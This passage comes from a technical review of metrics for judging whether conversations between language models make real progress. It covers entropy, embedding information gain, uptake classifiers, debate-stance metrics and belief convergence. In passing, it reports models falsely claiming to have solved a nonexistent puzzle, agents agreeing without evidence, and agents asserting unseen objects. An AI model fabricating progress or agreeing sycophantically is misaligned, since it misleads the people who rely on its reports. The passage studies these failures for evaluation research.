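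### Combining variety, repetition and similarity

Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, designed a score specifically for conversations between language models. CORE multiplies three numbers:

CORE = (H / log K) × (1 − r)^α × (1 − c)^β

For the first, software sorts the dialogue into clusters, or "modes", and computes their entropy H. Dividing H by log K, where K is the maximum number of clusters, gives a value between 0 and 1 that is high when the dialogue is spread evenly over many modes. In the second, r is the share of phrases that occur more than once. In the third, c is the average cosine similarity between consecutive messages, so 1 − c is Progression with a window of one.

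The exponents come from the models' own word use. α measures how heavily they rely on a few common words, and β how quickly their vocabulary grows as they write more. Pandey and colleagues intended the exponents to allow for differences between models, but all else being equal, β lowers the score of models whose vocabulary grows faster. This is because 1 − c is usually below 1, so raising it to a larger power gives a smaller result. When c is 0.64, as in the building dialogue, the third number is 0.60 for β = 0.5 and 0.44 for β = 0.8.

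CORE penalizes repetition heavily because it multiplies its terms. A dialogue of identical messages scores 0 whatever its other qualities. In one printed negotiation, two models keep offering each other "a great deal" in almost the same words, and the dialogue scores 0.004.

Pandey and colleagues ran 5,760 dialogues between eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used a one-sentence prompt to have each pair solve a puzzle together, try to outwit an opponent in a negotiation or chat with no agenda. The average CORE score was 0.247 for casual chat, 0.163 for cooperation and 0.155 for competition. The last two are practically the same, given a standard deviation of about 0.16 in each. The higher score for chat may reflect the lack of a set subject rather than better conversation.

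The paper also concludes that cooperation produces both more repetition and faster vocabulary growth, but its data support only the claim about repetition. Cooperating models relied more on common words, but the average vocabulary growth exponent was 0.604 for cooperation and 0.600 for competition, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.84). Cooperating pairs also used fewer different words, about 1,059 compared with 1,163 for competing pairs.

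The printed dialogues show that the score has little to do with progress. The cooperative prompt mentions a puzzle but doesn't include one. In one dialogue, two models still claim to have found and decoded number sequences in a grid, and they congratulate each other. That dialogue scores 0.407, more than twice the cooperative average.

The highest score, 0.866, went to a chat about novels. The two models recommend thrillers and say goodbye. Then one writes an instruction to produce a story about time travel, and they take turns writing it. The sudden change of subject raises the score by adding a new mode, new phrases and a large distance between messages.

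### Steps, starting points and goals

One way to distinguish building on an idea from drifting away from it is to compare each version with a fixed reference point. In experiments where a model repeatedly rewrote a sentence, Tacheny measured each version's calibrated similarity to the previous version and to the original. When the model was told to paraphrase, average similarity was above 0.85 between successive versions and settled at about 0.75 with the original. When it was told to summarise the text and negate its main idea "in an abstract way", the figures were below 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. Both loops used the same model and starting sentence, so the instruction accounts for much of the difference.

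The second loop shows that a long path is ambiguous. Adding "not" to a sentence barely moves its embedding, but these negations used new abstract language each time and moved it far. An observer who saw only the distances could not tell whether the text still negated the original claim or no longer addressed it.

A vector for the conversation's goal might work better than its opening message. In the test dialogues, the topic direction t can serve as this vector. Messages in the echo and building dialogues have a cosine of 0.8 with t, and drifting messages have a cosine of 0. Multiplying Progression by this cosine finally ranks building first, with a score of 0.29, while echo and drift score 0. The contradiction scores 0.04 if its messages are as close to the topic as those in the echo and building dialogues.

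This result depends on having a good vector for the goal. It would be just as high if all six new points were false.

### Predicting satisfaction from the path

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) tested many such features on about 2,100 conversations between people and an assistant. Each person wrote down a goal and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The features include the assistant's similarity to its own earlier replies, the distance between each prompt and its reply, changes in that distance over time and the distance of each reply from the stated goal. The paper calls its approach geometric, but it also uses the number of turns, how long each turn took and the gaps between them.

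Gooding and Grefenstette trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict satisfaction from these features. They then gave it pairs of conversations with different ratings and checked how often it predicted a higher rating for the one people had rated higher, which guessing would get right half the time. The test covered 5,423 pairs from 76 people, and each person's ratings were left out of the training data when the forest was tested on that person. For comparison, a language model estimated each rating from the full transcript.

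| Information used | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Path and timing features | 68.20 |
| Full transcript, read by a language model | 70.04 |
| Both | 80.17 |

The first two results did not differ reliably (p = 0.24). The two methods made different choices on 38.7% of the pairs, close to the 43% or so expected if their errors were unrelated, which explains why combining them helped so much. The features did better than the language model on creative tasks (74.4% against 67.5%) but worse on accessibility support (70.6% against 75.1%).

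The comparison somewhat favours the features. The forest learned from thousands of people's ratings of this assistant, whereas the researchers only adjusted the language model's prompt. The language model also had to answer with a whole number from 1 to 5, so it could easily give two conversations the same score. Part of the gain from combining the two methods may come from the forest's training and finer scale. Even so, 68% is substantial for a method that does not read the words.

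Repetition by the assistant was one of the clearest signs of dissatisfaction. The more similar its two most similar replies were, the less satisfied people tended to be, in five of the six largest task categories. Satisfaction was slightly higher when replies stayed close to the prompts they answered. It was also higher when people's next prompts moved further from the assistant's last reply, perhaps because they had what they needed and could move on. Closeness therefore meant different things depending on who was replying to whom, which cumulative similarity does not capture.

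The results are less encouraging for a goal vector. On average, people were more satisfied when the assistant's replies, including the final one, were further from their stated goal. The wording of the goals may explain this. One person wrote that they wanted "a casual conversation about what I was watching on tv". A reply that named the right programme would have served this goal, but it would have resembled the sentence less than an unhelpful reply about having a conversation.

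### The "coherently wrong" effect

Gooding and Grefenstette also looked at pairs of features, including semantic cohesion (the average similarity of a person's prompts to the whole conversation before them) and the trend in the distance between prompts and replies. Satisfaction was highest when cohesion was high and replies were getting closer to the prompts, and lowest when cohesion was high but replies were getting further away. They call the second case "coherently wrong" and conclude that people dislike an erratic assistant less than one that stays on topic without helping.

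The effect would matter a great deal for measuring progress, because it implies that coherence makes a failing conversation worse. However, the paper's text and tables contradict each other on cohesion. According to the text, more cohesion goes with higher satisfaction. But the cohesion feature is defined as a similarity, and its coefficients in the tables are negative (−3.04 overall and −7.33 for casual conversation), which would mean that more cohesion goes with lower satisfaction.

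If the researchers computed a distance, the text is right about the general trend, but the "coherently wrong" result reverses: the least satisfied people would be those whose conversations were incoherent and getting worse. If the feature is a similarity, as defined, the "coherently wrong" result holds and the text is wrong about the trend. The finding that satisfied people moved further from the assistant's last reply fits the second reading better, but doesn't settle the question.

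A related result avoids this problem because a low value means consistent prompts in both the text and the definition. Satisfaction fell sharply when people kept their prompts consistent while the replies moved further from them. The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because Gooding and Grefenstette report a difference of 12.03 in satisfaction between the best and worst combinations, and the ratings span only four points. The fitted surface probably extends into combinations with little or no data.

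"Wrong" is also an interpretation, since the features measure how far a reply is from its prompt, not whether it is correct. A fluent false answer can be very close to the question. The ratings measure satisfaction, which flattery might raise without any progress.

Most of the same distances could be used to score a conversation between two language models, but the trained forest would not transfer directly. Models have no clear equivalent of the pauses when a person is thinking or losing patience, and neither model takes the role of a person with a need to satisfy. The models' own ratings might also be unreliable, since Claudius and its CEO might well have given their overnight messages the highest score. Someone outside the conversation would therefore have to supply new ratings, preferably of what it achieved rather than how pleasant it was.

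## Can information gain be computed from embeddings?

Multiplying distance between messages by closeness to a goal ranked the building dialogue first, but there was little reason to trust the formula beyond that result. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) derives a measure from similar quantities. It scores conversations in which a user asks questions and a model answers them. Information gain is how much a message reduces uncertainty about a question, and the method estimates it from embeddings alone, without an answer key or a second model as judge.

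### Three requirements

He et al. want their measure to give a score of zero to any sentence that is irrelevant to the question, never give a negative score, and give a sentence a lower score if the conversation already contains similar ones.

Suppose a player in a guessing game must identify one of 100 equally likely cities. An answer that leaves 25 candidates has an information gain of ln(100/25) = 1.39, where ln is the natural logarithm. Hearing the same answer again still leaves 25, so the gain is ln(25/25) = 0. Gains in this game are never negative because a true answer can only rule cities out. But messages in a real conversation can be false, and a false answer in the game may rule out the right city. A measure without negative gains would still count that as progress.

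### A shrinking cloud

Nobody can list every possible answer to an ordinary question, so the method instead represents uncertainty as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in embedding space. The distribution starts out equally wide in every direction. Each sentence of an answer counts as a noisy measurement in the direction of its embedding, which narrows the distribution in that direction and leaves its width unchanged at right angles to it. The information gain is the logarithm of the factor by which the distribution's volume shrinks. A sentence that makes a new point produces more gain than a repeated one because the distribution is still wide in its direction.

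In practice, software splits each answer into sentences and bullet points and embeds them. It gives each one a weight w, equal to its cosine similarity to the user's latest question, and sets weights below 0.05 to zero. It then updates the precision matrix J, a table of numbers that records how narrow the cloud is in each direction:

J after = J before + (w₁/σ²) z₁z₁ᵀ + (w₂/σ²) z₂z₂ᵀ + …

Here z₁ is the embedding of the first sentence, and z₁z₁ᵀ is its outer product with itself, the table of products of every two numbers in the vector. The noise variance σ² is smaller when the measurements are more reliable. The gain from the answer is

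gain = ½ ln(det J after / det J before)

The determinant, det, is the product of the precisions along the cloud's main axes. Precision is 1 divided by variance, and variance is a squared width, so halving the cloud's volume multiplies the determinant by four. Taking half the logarithm undoes the squaring. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related fact. If a table contains the dot products of a set of vectors, its determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box that has those vectors as edges. Vectors that point in nearly the same direction form a flat box with little volume.

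If the first message of the echo dialogue is treated as a single sentence and the question is the topic, the message's weight is 0.8. With the noise variance and the cloud's starting variance both set to 1, the message raises precision in its direction from 1 to 1.8, a gain of ½ ln 1.8 = 0.29. Repeating it raises precision to 2.6 and adds 0.18, and the sixth copy adds only 0.07. In the building dialogue, the second message adds 0.25 and the sixth adds 0.19, because each one narrows the cloud in a partly new direction.

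He and colleagues prove that gains calculated this way are never negative and diminish with repetition. The sum of the gains depends only on the cloud at the start and at the end, so if the question stays the same, shuffling the messages leaves the total unchanged, as it does with the Vendi score.

They offer a second justification that doesn't require real uncertainty to be Gaussian. Among distributions with a given spread, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the logarithm of a determinant can set an upper limit on the information that sentences with that spread can carry. But varied nonsense can also have a high limit, because the limit only measures how much information the sentences could carry.

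### Scores for the test dialogues

The table extends the calculation to all the test dialogues, again with both variances set to 1 and the topic as the question.

| Dialogue | Gain with relevance weights | Gain without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Contradiction | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Building | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Building with uptake | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Drift | 0 | 2.08 |

With weights, the two building dialogues score highest and drift scores lowest. Without weights, drift scores highest by a wide margin, because its six unrelated messages narrow the cloud in six different directions. The contradiction scores slightly higher than the echo because its two messages have slightly different vectors, not because either speaker has answered the other.

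Information gain never falls as messages are added, so a long enough echo still overtakes a short productive conversation. Nineteen echoed messages score 1.39, just above the six building messages. Under cumulative similarity, the echo needs only four messages to overtake them. The crossover also depends on the assumed noise variance. At 0.25, the default that He and colleagues use, the building dialogue scores 3.25 and the echo needs 208 messages to overtake it.

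A more serious problem arises if the embeddings lie in a narrow cone. Suppose, as before, that unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.75 instead of 0. Off-topic messages then keep most of their weight, and drift scores 1.19, ahead of building at 1.12 and echo at 0.95. Increasing β, the power to which the method raises each cosine before using it as a weight, can help. Changing β from its default of 1 to 6 lowers building to 0.97 and drift to 0.42. Anyone using an embedding model like those in the E5 family would therefore need to adjust the weights first.

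### Agreement with preferences

He and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of conversations in which one was preferred to the other, leaving out ties. They counted the conversation with the higher total gain as the measure's choice. For comparison, six language models rated the same conversations. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method's choice was the preferred conversation.

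| Method | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain from embeddings | 84.03 | 65.80 | 71.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.93 | 65.58 | 69.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.96 | 66.14 | 71.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 76.50 | 60.19 | 70.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 76.47 | 64.74 | 70.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.05 | 66.42 | 69.16 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 72.27 | 65.27 | 70.75 |

These are good results for a formula that doesn't generate or interpret any text, but the comparison favors it. The judges all date from 2025. Each rated the conversations separately with a whole number from 1 to 10, and a tie counted as a wrong choice. He and colleagues acknowledge that asking the judges to compare two conversations directly might have improved their results. The measure's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on MT-Bench is also small, at about five pairs out of roughly 240, a test size implied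 by the 3.2 percentage point variation in random guessing.

People often disagree about these conversations too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), two people chose the same answer in 81% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties. The 84.03% doesn't show that the measure outperforms a person, because it is agreement with a majority vote, which is usually more stable than one person's opinion. Raw percentages also include agreement by chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7% agreement between people on MT-Bench but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) explains that GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback scores, so that result doesn't concern human preferences.

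The most important missing comparison is with a rule that always chooses the longer answer. Adding text can raise the information-gain score but never lower it, and people tend to prefer longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), visitors to a website compared chatbots, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Those votes concerned other models and questions, but they suggest that length alone could account for much of the agreement.

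He and colleagues tested whether padding raises the score by adding text to 100 UltraFeedback answers, each addition twice as long as the original. With their default embedding model, irrelevant text raised the score by about 1% on average and repeated sentences by less than 1%. Relevant text from other answers to the same prompt raised it by 122%.

The test is less reassuring than these figures suggest. The researchers chose irrelevant text with a low similarity to the question, and that similarity also sets the text's weight, so a small effect was almost guaranteed. The effect of repeating sentences was smaller than the formula predicts. At the default settings, the formula gives a sentence with a weight of 0.6 a score of 0.61 alone and 1.05 with two extra copies. Perhaps the software discards exact duplicates, although the published algorithm has no such step. The test also didn't include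 paraphrases, which are how one model would usually echo another. Other models' answers to the same prompt probably repeat some of the original answer's content in different words, yet adding them more than doubled the score.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced information gain with cumulative similarity, the sum of the cosines between each reply and the conversation so far. On MT-Bench, this sum identified the preferred conversation only 44.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Whatever role length plays, accounting for what earlier messages already covered appears to matter.

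The size of the embedding model made little difference. One with about two million parameters reached 80.25% on MT-Bench, and one with four billion reached 84.83%. The small model scored 100 pairs in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the judges took between 132 and 633 seconds through online services. This speed would help an operator who has thousands of agent conversations to check.

### Two agents instead of a user and an assistant

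In the original setting, the user's questions determine what is relevant, and only the assistant's answers earn credit. When two models talk to each other, any message may be a question, an answer or both.

One option is to treat the partner's last message as the question. An echo then gets the maximum weight of 1. If the opening message gets the same weight as the others, echo scores 0.97 and building 1.17, so building's lead shrinks by more than half. This choice also fails when partners drift off topic together. Once both agents in Project Vend had turned to "eternal transcendence", each message was relevant to the one before it.

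A fixed description of the task avoids both problems, but it can undervalue a contribution that changes how the partners should see the task. For example, a remark about a 1958 law may have little in common with a request to price onions, so it may get a low weight. In Furuya and Kitagawa's open-topic conversations, there was no task to describe until the models had chosen a question.

Dividing the credit between speakers is also difficult. The total is a sum over messages, so one could add up each speaker's gains, but the result depends on the order of the messages. In the building dialogue, the first speaker gets 0.72 and the second 0.65, although their contributions differ only in when they came. Averaging over every possible order would remove the first speaker's advantage, but also any credit for making a point first.

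The score also doesn't require the speakers to use each other's work. Like Progression and the Vendi score, it falls when they build on what the other has said. Two models could write separate reports on the same subject, and alternating passages from them could score as well as a real collaboration. A fairer test would subtract the gain one model achieves alone in the same number of words.

Variety can even be a sign that the models don't know the answer. Li and colleagues have a model answer the same question several times and interpret a large log-determinant as uncertainty, the opposite of how He and colleagues interpret it. Both interpretations make sense in their settings, since the sentences within an answer should differ but repeated answers to a factual question should not. In a conversation between two models, six messages with different vectors could be six complementary points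 or six incompatible guesses, and the score would be the same.

### Why geometry alone cannot test truth

Any measure that uses only the embedding vectors, including cumulative similarity, Progression and the Vendi score, gives a fluent fabrication the same score as a sound argument if their vectors are the same. Improving the formula can't recover a difference that the embedding model didn't preserve.

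The information-gain formula also ignores whether measurements agree or contradict each other. In the statistical model behind it, each measurement has a direction and a reading. "X is safe" and "X is not safe" could be opposite readings along the same direction. But the width of the cloud depends only on the directions and the noise, so the method never estimates the readings. Two contradictory readings therefore shrink the cloud as much as two matching ones. He and colleagues point out that a model that also estimated the noise could become less certain after inconsistent evidence. They kept the noise fixed, which makes the calculation fast and ensures that gains are never negative.

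Marín (2026) argues in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that false statements have nearly the same vectors as true ones whenever the two share vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, because contrastive training groups texts by these features. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both plausible answers to a question about Australia's capital. How often true and false statements overlap in this way is an empirical question, and Marín notes that nobody has proved that such errors are inseparable from true statements in every embedding model.

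Marín tested the argument on TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers to 817 questions with common misconceptions. A randomly chosen true answer had a higher cosine similarity to the question than a randomly chosen false one only 36.5% of the time. If similarity were unrelated to truth, this would happen half the time. Relevance weights based on this cosine would therefore tend to favour the misconceptions. Writing style may explain part of the result, since the true answers were longer and more hedged.

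Embeddings can detect some fabrications. Marín had a non-expert invent answers to 212 questions. The correct answer was closer to the question than the invented one in 69% to 78% of cases, depending on the embedding model. Detection was much better when the invented answer borrowed vocabulary from a neighbouring field (88%) than when it kept the usual form of a technical description and changed the facts (57%). The embeddings seem to have detected unusual wording more than falsehood.

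Comparing answers with source documents doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested this on ChatGPT fabrications from the HaluEval collection. An embedding threshold set to catch about 95% of the fabrications also flagged every faithful answer. A GPT-4o-mini judge flagged only 7% of faithful answers, but caught just 67% of the fabrications. At a threshold that caught the same share, embeddings still flagged about 78% of faithful answers. On the same collection, however, Marín separated true from false answers well by measuring how close each answer was to the question. Marín attributes this to the instruction to write something false, which left traces that ordinary errors would lack.

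A study by He and colleagues reports a result that seems to contradict Marín's argument. They compared true statements with copies in which they swapped one name, such as a country's capital, for a wrong one. The true statement had the higher information gain in about 66% of pairs at the default settings and 93% at the best settings. A larger embedding model came close to 100% at many settings. This is likely because embedding models learn which names go together, so "Berlin" is closer to a question about Germany than another capital is. That helps when the familiar association is correct, but in TruthfulQA it is often the misconception. The 93% is also the best result from many settings tried on the same test. He and colleagues say that higher information gain doesn't imply correctness.

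### Gain about a known answer

Measuring uncertainty requires specifying what it is about. When the correct answer is known, one can measure how much more predictable each step of the dialogue makes that answer, without using embeddings.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, did this to train agents that search for information. After each use of a tool, such as opening a web page, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how probable the correct answer is, given everything found so far. The frozen model doesn't choose the answer or judge the agent's reasoning. The credit for a step is

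credit = ln(gap before / gap after)

The gap is 0.1 minus the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so it shrinks towards 0.1 as the answer becomes certain. Reducing the gap from 5.2 to 5.1 scores 0.02, while reducing it from 0.3 to 0.2 scores 0.41. The same reduction therefore scores higher when it brings the answer close to certain.

Unlike information gain from embeddings, this credit can be negative: a step loses points if it makes the correct answer less predictable, however relevant and original it is. The total credit depends only on the first and last gaps, so extra steps cannot raise it unless they make the answer more predictable. This holds only for the basic credit. In training, Tao and colleagues also gave each step a share of the credit from the next few steps and took account of whether the final answer was correct.

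The results suggest that the credit identifies useful steps. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches through a fixed collection of documents, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 7.2 before training. It scored 30.0 when trained only on whether its final answers were correct, and 35.6 when the training also credited individual steps. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6 in the same three conditions. These results come from single training runs, so small differences between versions of the method may be due to chance.

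Related methods differ in how they measure the answer's probability. *CIGPO* (2026) also uses a frozen model but takes the plain change in log-probability, without dividing by the remaining gap. *A²TGPO* (2026) follows earlier work in using the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer. Because that model keeps changing, the same evidence can earn different credit at different stages of training.

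For two models in conversation, one could apply the calculation after each message instead of each tool call. A message that only echoed the other model would usually score low, and a convincing fabrication would lose points if it made the correct answer less likely under the frozen model. In the onion case, with "the contract is illegal" as the known answer, most of the credit would go to the remark about the law. But a model that asserted the right answer would also score high, even if it had guessed. The frozen model also needs enough background knowledge for useful evidence to raise the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

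The larger limitation is that the measure needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of one particular output is a reliable guide when a task requires a long program or has many acceptable answers. An operator also couldn't use the measure to warn of problems while agents are working on a question with no known answer. A developer could still use it to compare pairs of models on practice questions, but would then have to check that pairs that do well on short factual questions also do well on open-ended work.

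## Which measures read what the models actually say?

A claim and its denial can have nearly the same embedding, and TRACE can credit useful steps only when the answer is known. Measures that work from the text can avoid both problems. They track whether a reply depends on the previous message, which side each speaker takes, what reasons it gives, or which facts it passes on. Many use a language model to interpret the text, so their results depend on how well it does this.

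### Replies that fit only one message

Education researchers use "uptake" to mean that a teacher builds on what a student has just said, whether by repeating it, acknowledging it or using it to say something further. *Measuring Conversational Uptake* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2021) scores uptake by how easily a classifier can tell the teacher's actual reply from replies picked at random, since a reply that would fit any remark shows no uptake of the student's particular one.

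The classifier reads a student's remark s and a reply t and estimates the probability p(t, s) that t really followed s. With t′ standing for a random reply, the score is

uptake = ln 2 + ½ [ln p(t, s) + average of ln(1 − p(t′, s))]

Suppose the classifier gives every random reply a probability of 0.1. A student says that 70 minus 10 is 60, and the teacher asks, "Why did we take away 10?" If the classifier gives this reply 0.9, it scores 0.59 out of a possible 0.69. "Great answer!" could follow almost anything, and at a probability of 0.3 it scores only 0.04. (The paper prints a minus sign before the bracket, which would reverse the ranking, but its experiments use p(t, s) directly.)

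To check the measure, maths teachers and trained classroom observers rated 2,246 exchanges from US elementary school lessons as low, mid or high in uptake. The classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.540 with their average ratings. The share of the student's words that reappeared in the reply correlated almost as strongly, at 0.523. Cosine similarity between embeddings of the two utterances correlated less strongly, at 0.39 to 0.45 depending on the embedding model.

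Repetition could therefore account for most of the score's success in classrooms, but the two measures differed more elsewhere. In a collection of phone conversations, the classifier scored answers, reformulations and completions of the other speaker's sentence clearly higher than word overlap did. In 4,604 written tutoring sessions, students were slightly more satisfied when their tutor's uptake score was higher (0.069 standard deviations for each standard deviation of uptake), while word overlap had no reliable relationship with satisfaction. In one poorly rated session, the tutor answered successive messages with "great answer!", "great try!" and "sure. no worries!", the last after the student had asked for further explanation.

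Demszky and colleagues suggest that repeating a student's words helps in a classroom, where it ensures that everyone has heard them, but adds little in text-based tutoring, where both people can read them. Two language models can also read each other's messages, so their dialogues are probably closer to tutoring than to classroom discussion.

However, the score doesn't penalise echo, because a word-for-word restatement is easy to match with its source, as is a flat denial. Conversations between language models would also need harder comparisons, because models write long replies that restate the subject, and a classifier could match those by subject alone. If the random replies came from other conversations about the same question, much as in Wang and colleagues' artificial pairs, the classifier would have to rely on what the partner said.

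Another approach is to label each message by type and look at which types follow which. *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of 107 group discussions of chess puzzles, counts uptake when a different speaker responds suitably within the next three messages. Even a bare "I agree" can count if it follows a reason. *Constructing Reliable Social Networks from Conversational Data* (2025) uses a stricter scale for classroom talk. It rates engagement with another person's idea as low for brief agreement, medium for a specific reference or a request for clarification, and high for new information, a reasoned challenge or an extension. This scale comes closer to measuring constructive progress, although a false extension would still rate high.

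### Tracking stances and reasons through a debate

Even when every reply in a debate shows uptake, one speaker may win over all the others in the first round. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tracks agents' stances to look for such failures. In each round, every agent states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and explains it. A judge model reads the debate so far and gives the explanation a quality score q between 0 and 1. Unlike the disagreement collapse rate, these metrics need no answer key.

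Engagement is the average of q × |change in stance| over all agents and all rounds after the first. An agent that never changes its stance contributes nothing, and one that changes it without a good reason contributes little. Responsiveness counts the changes that bring an agent closer to the average of the others' previous stances, and also gives more weight to well-explained ones.

To measure influence asymmetry, software credits an agent with q each time another agent moves closer to its previous stance. Dividing each agent's credit by the total gives its share of the influence. With A agents and H as the entropy of those shares,

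asymmetry = 1 − H / ln A

This is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when a single agent has all of it.

Balance describes how disagreement shrinks. The spread of opinion in a round is the standard deviation of the agents' stances. Over T rounds,

balance = (1 − largest fall in one round / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (T − 2))

A reversal is a switch between rising and falling spread. Balance is 0 if all the convergence happens in one round. The formula requires at least three rounds, and a debate in which nobody moves gets a perfect 1 because its spread never falls. Engagement would be 0 in such a debate, so it helps to read the metrics together.

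The other two metrics describe the outcome. Stability is the share of agents that could not become more satisfied by changing only their own final stance. Agent utility is the average change in the agents' satisfaction from the first round to the last. Both rely on asking the agents how satisfied they are.

Pitre and colleagues tested the four process metrics by instructing GPT-4o agents to misbehave in political debates. The table gives the percentage by which each metric worsened.

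| Instructed behaviour | Engagement | Responsiveness | Evenness of influence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change position | 81 | 18 | 5 | 22 |
| Ignore the others | 21 | 79 | 7 | 19 |
| Agree without evidence | 64 | 31 | 42 | 38 |
| One agent dominates | 26 | 34 | 83 | 29 |
| Keep switching sides | 58 | 52 | 11 | 55 |
| Converge early | 33 | 27 | 24 | 76 |

Each metric worsened most under the behaviour it was designed to detect. No metric specifically targets sycophancy, but agreeing without evidence lowered engagement by 64%. Agents that agree this way change their stances, so the fall must come largely from q, which the judge model scored lower because the reasons were missing.

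The metrics also matched human preferences better than simpler scores did. Annotators compared 60 pairs of debates on city planning and 60 on politics, choosing the debate with better deliberation in each pair. The average of the four process metrics matched their choice in 70% to 75% of cases, depending on the subject and the models. Whether a debate reached consensus matched it in 51% to 57% of cases, and a judge model's overall score in 56% to 63%. For GPT-4o on city planning, the process metrics led the judge's score by 12 percentage points, or about seven pairs out of 60.

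The instructions to annotators may have contributed to this result, because the criteria they listed (engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence) are close to what the metrics measure. The result shows the formulas capture those qualities reasonably well, but annotators might have chosen differently if asked which debate had achieved more.

A test on 100 MMLU-Pro questions instead compared the measures with whether the final answer was right. The process average correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the judge and 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the majority was wrong at first, debates with high process scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, and those with low scores 40% of the time. Part of this difference is built into the measure, because a group can recover only if some members change their answers, and changing answers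 raises engagement.

Accuracy rose as each metric went from low to moderate, but in several cases it then leveled off or fell. The multiple-choice versions of the metrics also depend heavily on agreement. Responsiveness goes up when a model switches to a more popular answer, and stability is perfect even when all the models give the same wrong answer.

### Checking messages against what each agent has seen

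Stances show whether agents agree but not whether they have told each other anything. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, could check this because they had a full record of what each agent had observed. Two simulated robots, each controlled by a language model, started in different rooms of a house and did chores together. Some tasks required both robots because only one could do things like clean or fill objects.

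Let V₁ and V₂ be the sets of things that the two agents have seen. Each agent's belief set, B₁ or B₂, also includes whatever its partner has mentioned to it. The measures are

observation convergence = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

belief convergence = |B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|

alignment gap = belief convergence − observation convergence

Here |V₁ ∩ V₂| is the number of things both agents have seen, and |V₁ ∪ V₂| is the number that at least one has seen. The alignment gap is the part of their shared belief that comes from talking instead of looking around. Information novelty is the share of the things mentioned in a message that the sender has seen and the receiver has not. Embedding-based information gain depends on a message's similarity to the question and to earlier messages, and does not track what the receiver already knew.

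Suppose the first agent has seen an apple, a book, a cup and a lamp, and the second has seen the cup, the lamp, a plate and a vase. They share two of six things, so observation convergence is 0.33. The first agent then mentions the apple and the cup. Only the apple is new to the second agent, so the message has a novelty of 0.5. The agents' belief sets now share three of six things, which raises belief convergence to 0.5 and gives an alignment gap of 0.17.

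If the first agent repeats the message, its novelty is still 0.5, because the second agent has heard about the apple but still hasn't seen it. The alignment gap stays at 0.17, so repetition doesn't improve it. Anyone using novelty to detect echo should compare messages with the receiver's belief set instead of what the receiver has seen.

In the experiments, talking made the agents look better coordinated while they achieved less. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, silent agents conflicted by choosing the same action on the same object in 94% of their joint decisions, and they completed 71% of tasks. When they could use a turn to send a message, conflicts fell to 1.5% of decisions, but they completed only 53% of tasks. Letting them send messages without using a turn more than tripled the number of messages and lowered task completion to 41%, with agents repeatedly sending nearly identical status updates.

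The published success rates do not fit the stated sample of 80 episodes, since 70.6% of 80 is 56.5. All five rates would fit 51 episodes, so the sample may have been smaller. The models are also old, but success fell with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large too.

The problem may have been that agents often mentioned objects neither had seen. According to the record of observations, these made up about two-thirds of the objects mentioned in the two main conditions, though some may have been plans or guesses. Only 8% to 12% of mentions told the receiver about something that only the sender had seen. In the condition where sending a message used up a turn, the alignment gap was −0.15, but it rose to 0.19 when Dongre and Hakkani-Tür left out the unseen objects.

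The negative sign partly reflects the definition of belief. In the example, suppose the first agent mentions a key and a hat that neither agent has seen. Both objects go into the second agent's belief set but not the first's, so belief convergence falls to 2/8 and the alignment gap falls to −0.08. If the definition assumed that agents believe what they say, the belief sets would share four of eight things and the gap would be 0.17, the same as for the true message. The measure would then count a shared invention as alignment. Counting unseen objects directly is safer than relying on the sign of the gap.

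The same method would work for sales negotiations between models, where a developer knows which inventory or budget each agent can access. It is harder to use in an open discussion, because nobody has a list of all the information a language model can draw on.

### Features of a constructive conversation

Zhou, Farag and Vlachos (2024), in *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment*, used regression to predict how a conversation turns out from many features at once. They used word lists and GPT-4 to record features such as hedging, politeness, questions, counterarguments and the quality of arguments, then calculated the average and trend of most features over each conversation before running the regression.

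One of the three datasets contains 542 conversations about Brexit, veganism or vaccination, most of them between a person and a chatbot. Afterwards, participants rated how far they thought people on the other side had good reasons for their views. Predictions from averaged word embeddings correlated at 0.39 with these ratings, and those from the best set of features at 0.45. Within single topics, the correlations for the embeddings fell to between −0.04 and 0.11, while those for the features stayed between 0.43 and 0.46. The embedding method had learned to recognise the topic and predict its average rating.

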